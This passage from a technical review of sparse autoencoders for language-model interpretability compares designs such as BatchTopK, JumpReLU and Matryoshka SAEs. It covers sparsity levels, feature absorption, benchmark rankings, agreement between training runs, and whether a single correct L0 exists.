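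The results for JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, fit this explanation. At low L0 it performed much like BatchTopK, but at high L0 it did clearly better in probing and its c_dec rose less. Its c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300, compared with about 200 for BatchTopK. The two designs also differ in their losses, and JumpReLU trains its thresholds together with the encoder, so separate thresholds may not be the only reason for the difference in results. A cleaner test would fit a separate threshold for each latent in a trained BatchTopK SAE, leave everything else unchanged, and repeat the probing.

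### Worse reconstruction, less absorption

Absorption makes the trade-off curve misleading because it makes an SAE look better than it is. Each time a specific latent replaces a general one, the SAE needs one fewer active latent and can use another to reduce the error elsewhere. A design that prevents absorption should therefore have a higher error at the same L0.

Matryoshka SAEs are such a design. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the dictionary into nested parts, like Russian dolls, and train each part to reconstruct the activation by itself:

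loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the sizes m.

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. The loss also has a term that revives dead latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they set m to 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and chose the active latents with BatchTopK.

Suppose that "starts with S" and "snake" are perpendicular features with a strength of 1, and that the smallest part contains the latent for S but not the one for "snake". On the word "snake", the squared error of this part is 1 if the S latent is on, because only the "snake" feature is missing from the reconstruction. The error is 2 if absorption has switched the S latent off, because both features are missing. Absorption thus adds 1 to the loss for every part that contains the general latent but not the specific one.

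There is no such penalty if both latents belong to the same part, so some absorption can remain. The smallest part is also a narrow dictionary, which makes feature hedging more likely. If "snake" made up 20% of the words starting with S, the S latent would lower the smallest part's error by taking on a "snake" component of about 0.2, by the calculation for a feature that occurs only with another. Matryoshka training may therefore reduce absorption but add some mixing. In a synthetic test with 20 features, Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE's latents matched the true directions with only small overlaps, while in an ordinary SAE the general latents switched off whenever a more specific one was active.

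At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, they report:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained instead of 28%, which is about 7% more error. That difference is larger than BatchTopK's advantage over TopK on GPT-2, which was only 3 to 6%. Preferring BatchTopK because of that advantage would, by the same standard, mean rejecting the Matryoshka SAE, even though it has a tenth of the absorption.

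At higher L0s, Matryoshka reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK reconstructions did, even though BatchTopK explained more variance. That extra variance seems to have little effect on the predictions, so the difference in error overstates how much the model's performance suffers.

The Matryoshka SAEs probably do learn better latents, at least at moderate L0. Their low absorption alone would be weak evidence of this, since Bussmann and colleagues designed the loss to prevent absorption and first letters are only one kind of hierarchy. But they also did better than BatchTopK in sparse probing at every L0, and better than all the other designs at isolating a concept in a few latents. Their high F1 in *SynthSAEBench* is further evidence.

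Nesting has drawbacks besides the higher error. Training with five nested parts took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same latents reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level. The advantage in absorption also depends on L0, and it was reversed at a target L0 of 320 in the SoftSAE experiments.

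### How the scores change with L0

Karvonen and colleagues applied eight tests to over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They trained them on the same data, at L0s from 20 to about 1,000. The tests differ in the L0 at which SAEs tend to do best:

| Test | Best L0 |
|---|---|
| Explanation score | Low |
| Sparse probing with one latent | Moderate |
| Removing a misleading cue | Moderate |
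| Absorption | High |
| Language-model loss | High |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Above 400 |

RAVEL measures whether an SAE represents different facts about the same entity in separate latents. For example, researchers copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

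Explanation scores therefore favour a lower L0 than probing does, possibly partly because of how they are measured. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the average latent fires once in about 3,300 tokens at an L0 of 20, and once in about 330 at an L0 of 200. Many of the additional activations are likely to be weak, and a short description based mainly on the strongest examples may not cover them. The score could then fall as L0 rises even if the latents matched the model's features equally well.

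Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no L0 is best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. That range includes many of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too sparse. The two recommendations only partly conflict, because the lower one is also based on explanation scores and the probing tests differ. A classifier with 16 latents, unlike one with a single latent, can recombine a concept that a higher L0 has spread over several latents. Single-latent scores also fell within a narrow range, and Karvonen and colleagues found them poor at distinguishing designs, widths and L0s, so these 35 tasks may be too few to locate a peak.

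The ranking of designs changes from one test to another. At L0s below 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (an L1 design whose penalty gradually becomes more like a count of active latents) and plain ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly equal. But at L0s of roughly 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests. Wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest single-latent probing scores, although ReLU was the worst design at preserving predictions.

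These rankings come mostly from Gemma-2-2B and may not hold for other models. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage at removing misleading cues. Karvonen and colleagues think a small model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the tests to work.

Dictionary width involves a similar trade-off. Wider dictionaries reconstructed better and had higher explanation scores, but in most designs they also had more absorption and were worse at removing misleading cues. A wider SAE has room for more latents with specific meanings, which are easy to describe but can replace general ones. Only the Matryoshka SAEs generally got better at removing misleading cues as they grew wider, and their absorption barely increased.

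### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds the model's own features, another SAE trained from different random weights should find them too. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents per SAE. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its cosine similarity with some latent in that run was at least 0.7. At k = 64, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

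Agreement fell as the number of active latents rose:

| TopK's k | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| 48 | 0.882 | 56% | 8% |
| 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |

So reconstruction improved while reproducibility got worse. BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, had almost exactly the same figures at k = 64 as TopK. An L1 SAE with an L0 of 62 explained only 83% of the variance, but 81% of its latents reappeared in nearly every run.

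Greater agreement between runs at a lower L0 does not show that the latents are truer. Too low an L0 causes SAEs to mix features in ways that depend on the correlations between them. These correlations are the same in every run, so SAEs could agree on the same wrong directions. Too high an L0 allows many dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, and different runs can end in different ones. Agreement could therefore be highest when L0 is too low. Agreement also does not always decline as L0 rises. For JumpReLU, the share of latents that almost never reappeared was 5% at an L0 of 29, 3% at 58 and 4% at 93.

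Latents that rarely reappear across runs fire less than half as often as the reproducible ones. Removing them also does much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even after adjusting for how rarely they fire. Their directions differ from run to run but lie in much the same region of activation space, which has fewer effective dimensions than the region the reproducible latents occupy.

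Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in which 80 features had directions spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 reliably, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many pairs of directions can describe a point in a plane, and an SAE that has a latent close to the point can describe it with that latent alone. If a language model has groups of features like this, the number of features in an input is not well defined, and neither is the true L0.

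### One correct L0 or several

Probing results and c_dec both get worse when L0 falls below about 200 in two language models. This is the best evidence that a layer has a correct L0, because probing relies on labels and ignores the angles between decoder directions, which are all that c_dec uses. The feature mixing seen in the synthetic experiments may explain why both get worse.

Even on this reading, the correct L0 depends on both the layer and the SAE's width. Narrower SAEs had a lower correct L0 in the synthetic data, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect this to hold in general. They did not test it in language models, where all their SAEs had 32,768 latents. The best L0 may not keep rising with width. Extra latents raise it if they capture features that the SAE had missed, but lower it if they represent combinations of features that already have latents.

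The *SAEBench* results support the other reading, that the best L0 depends on the task. But on some of those tests, SAEs with a particular L0 would score better even if the latents were equally good at every L0. Language-model loss improves with better reconstruction, whatever the latents represent. RAVEL has a similar bias, because Karvonen and colleagues feed the SAE's reconstruction to the model without adding back the part the SAE missed. Explanation scores may have the opposite bias.

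The result from targeted probe perturbation is harder to dismiss, because the test normally adds the SAE's reconstruction error back. Better reconstruction therefore gives no direct advantage, yet scores are still best at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into one latent. This agrees with the mixing argument but does not explain why the best L0 is at least twice the best L0 for probing. Oddly, SAEs on an untrained Pythia-1B scored higher on this test than SAEs on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because classifiers on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy.

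Reconstruction error can fall smoothly even where the latents stop improving. Above an L0 of 200, it continues to fall while BatchTopK's probing scores get worse. The smooth error curves that Cunningham and colleagues found in 2023, which have no knee, are therefore weaker evidence against the existence of a correct L0 than they seemed. However, the peak in probing scores is not sharp either, and differences between inputs in how many features they contain could blur it, just as they could hide a knee in the error curve.

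For SAEs with 32,768 latents on these two models, the evidence therefore favors a range of reasonable L0s over a single correct value. The range includes 200 and excludes 10, and for BatchTopK it also excludes 2,000. It is still unclear whether the range extends down to 100, where many public SAEs are. Training SAEs of several widths on one layer and running the larger set of probing tasks on all of them would show how large the range is and whether it shifts with dictionary size.
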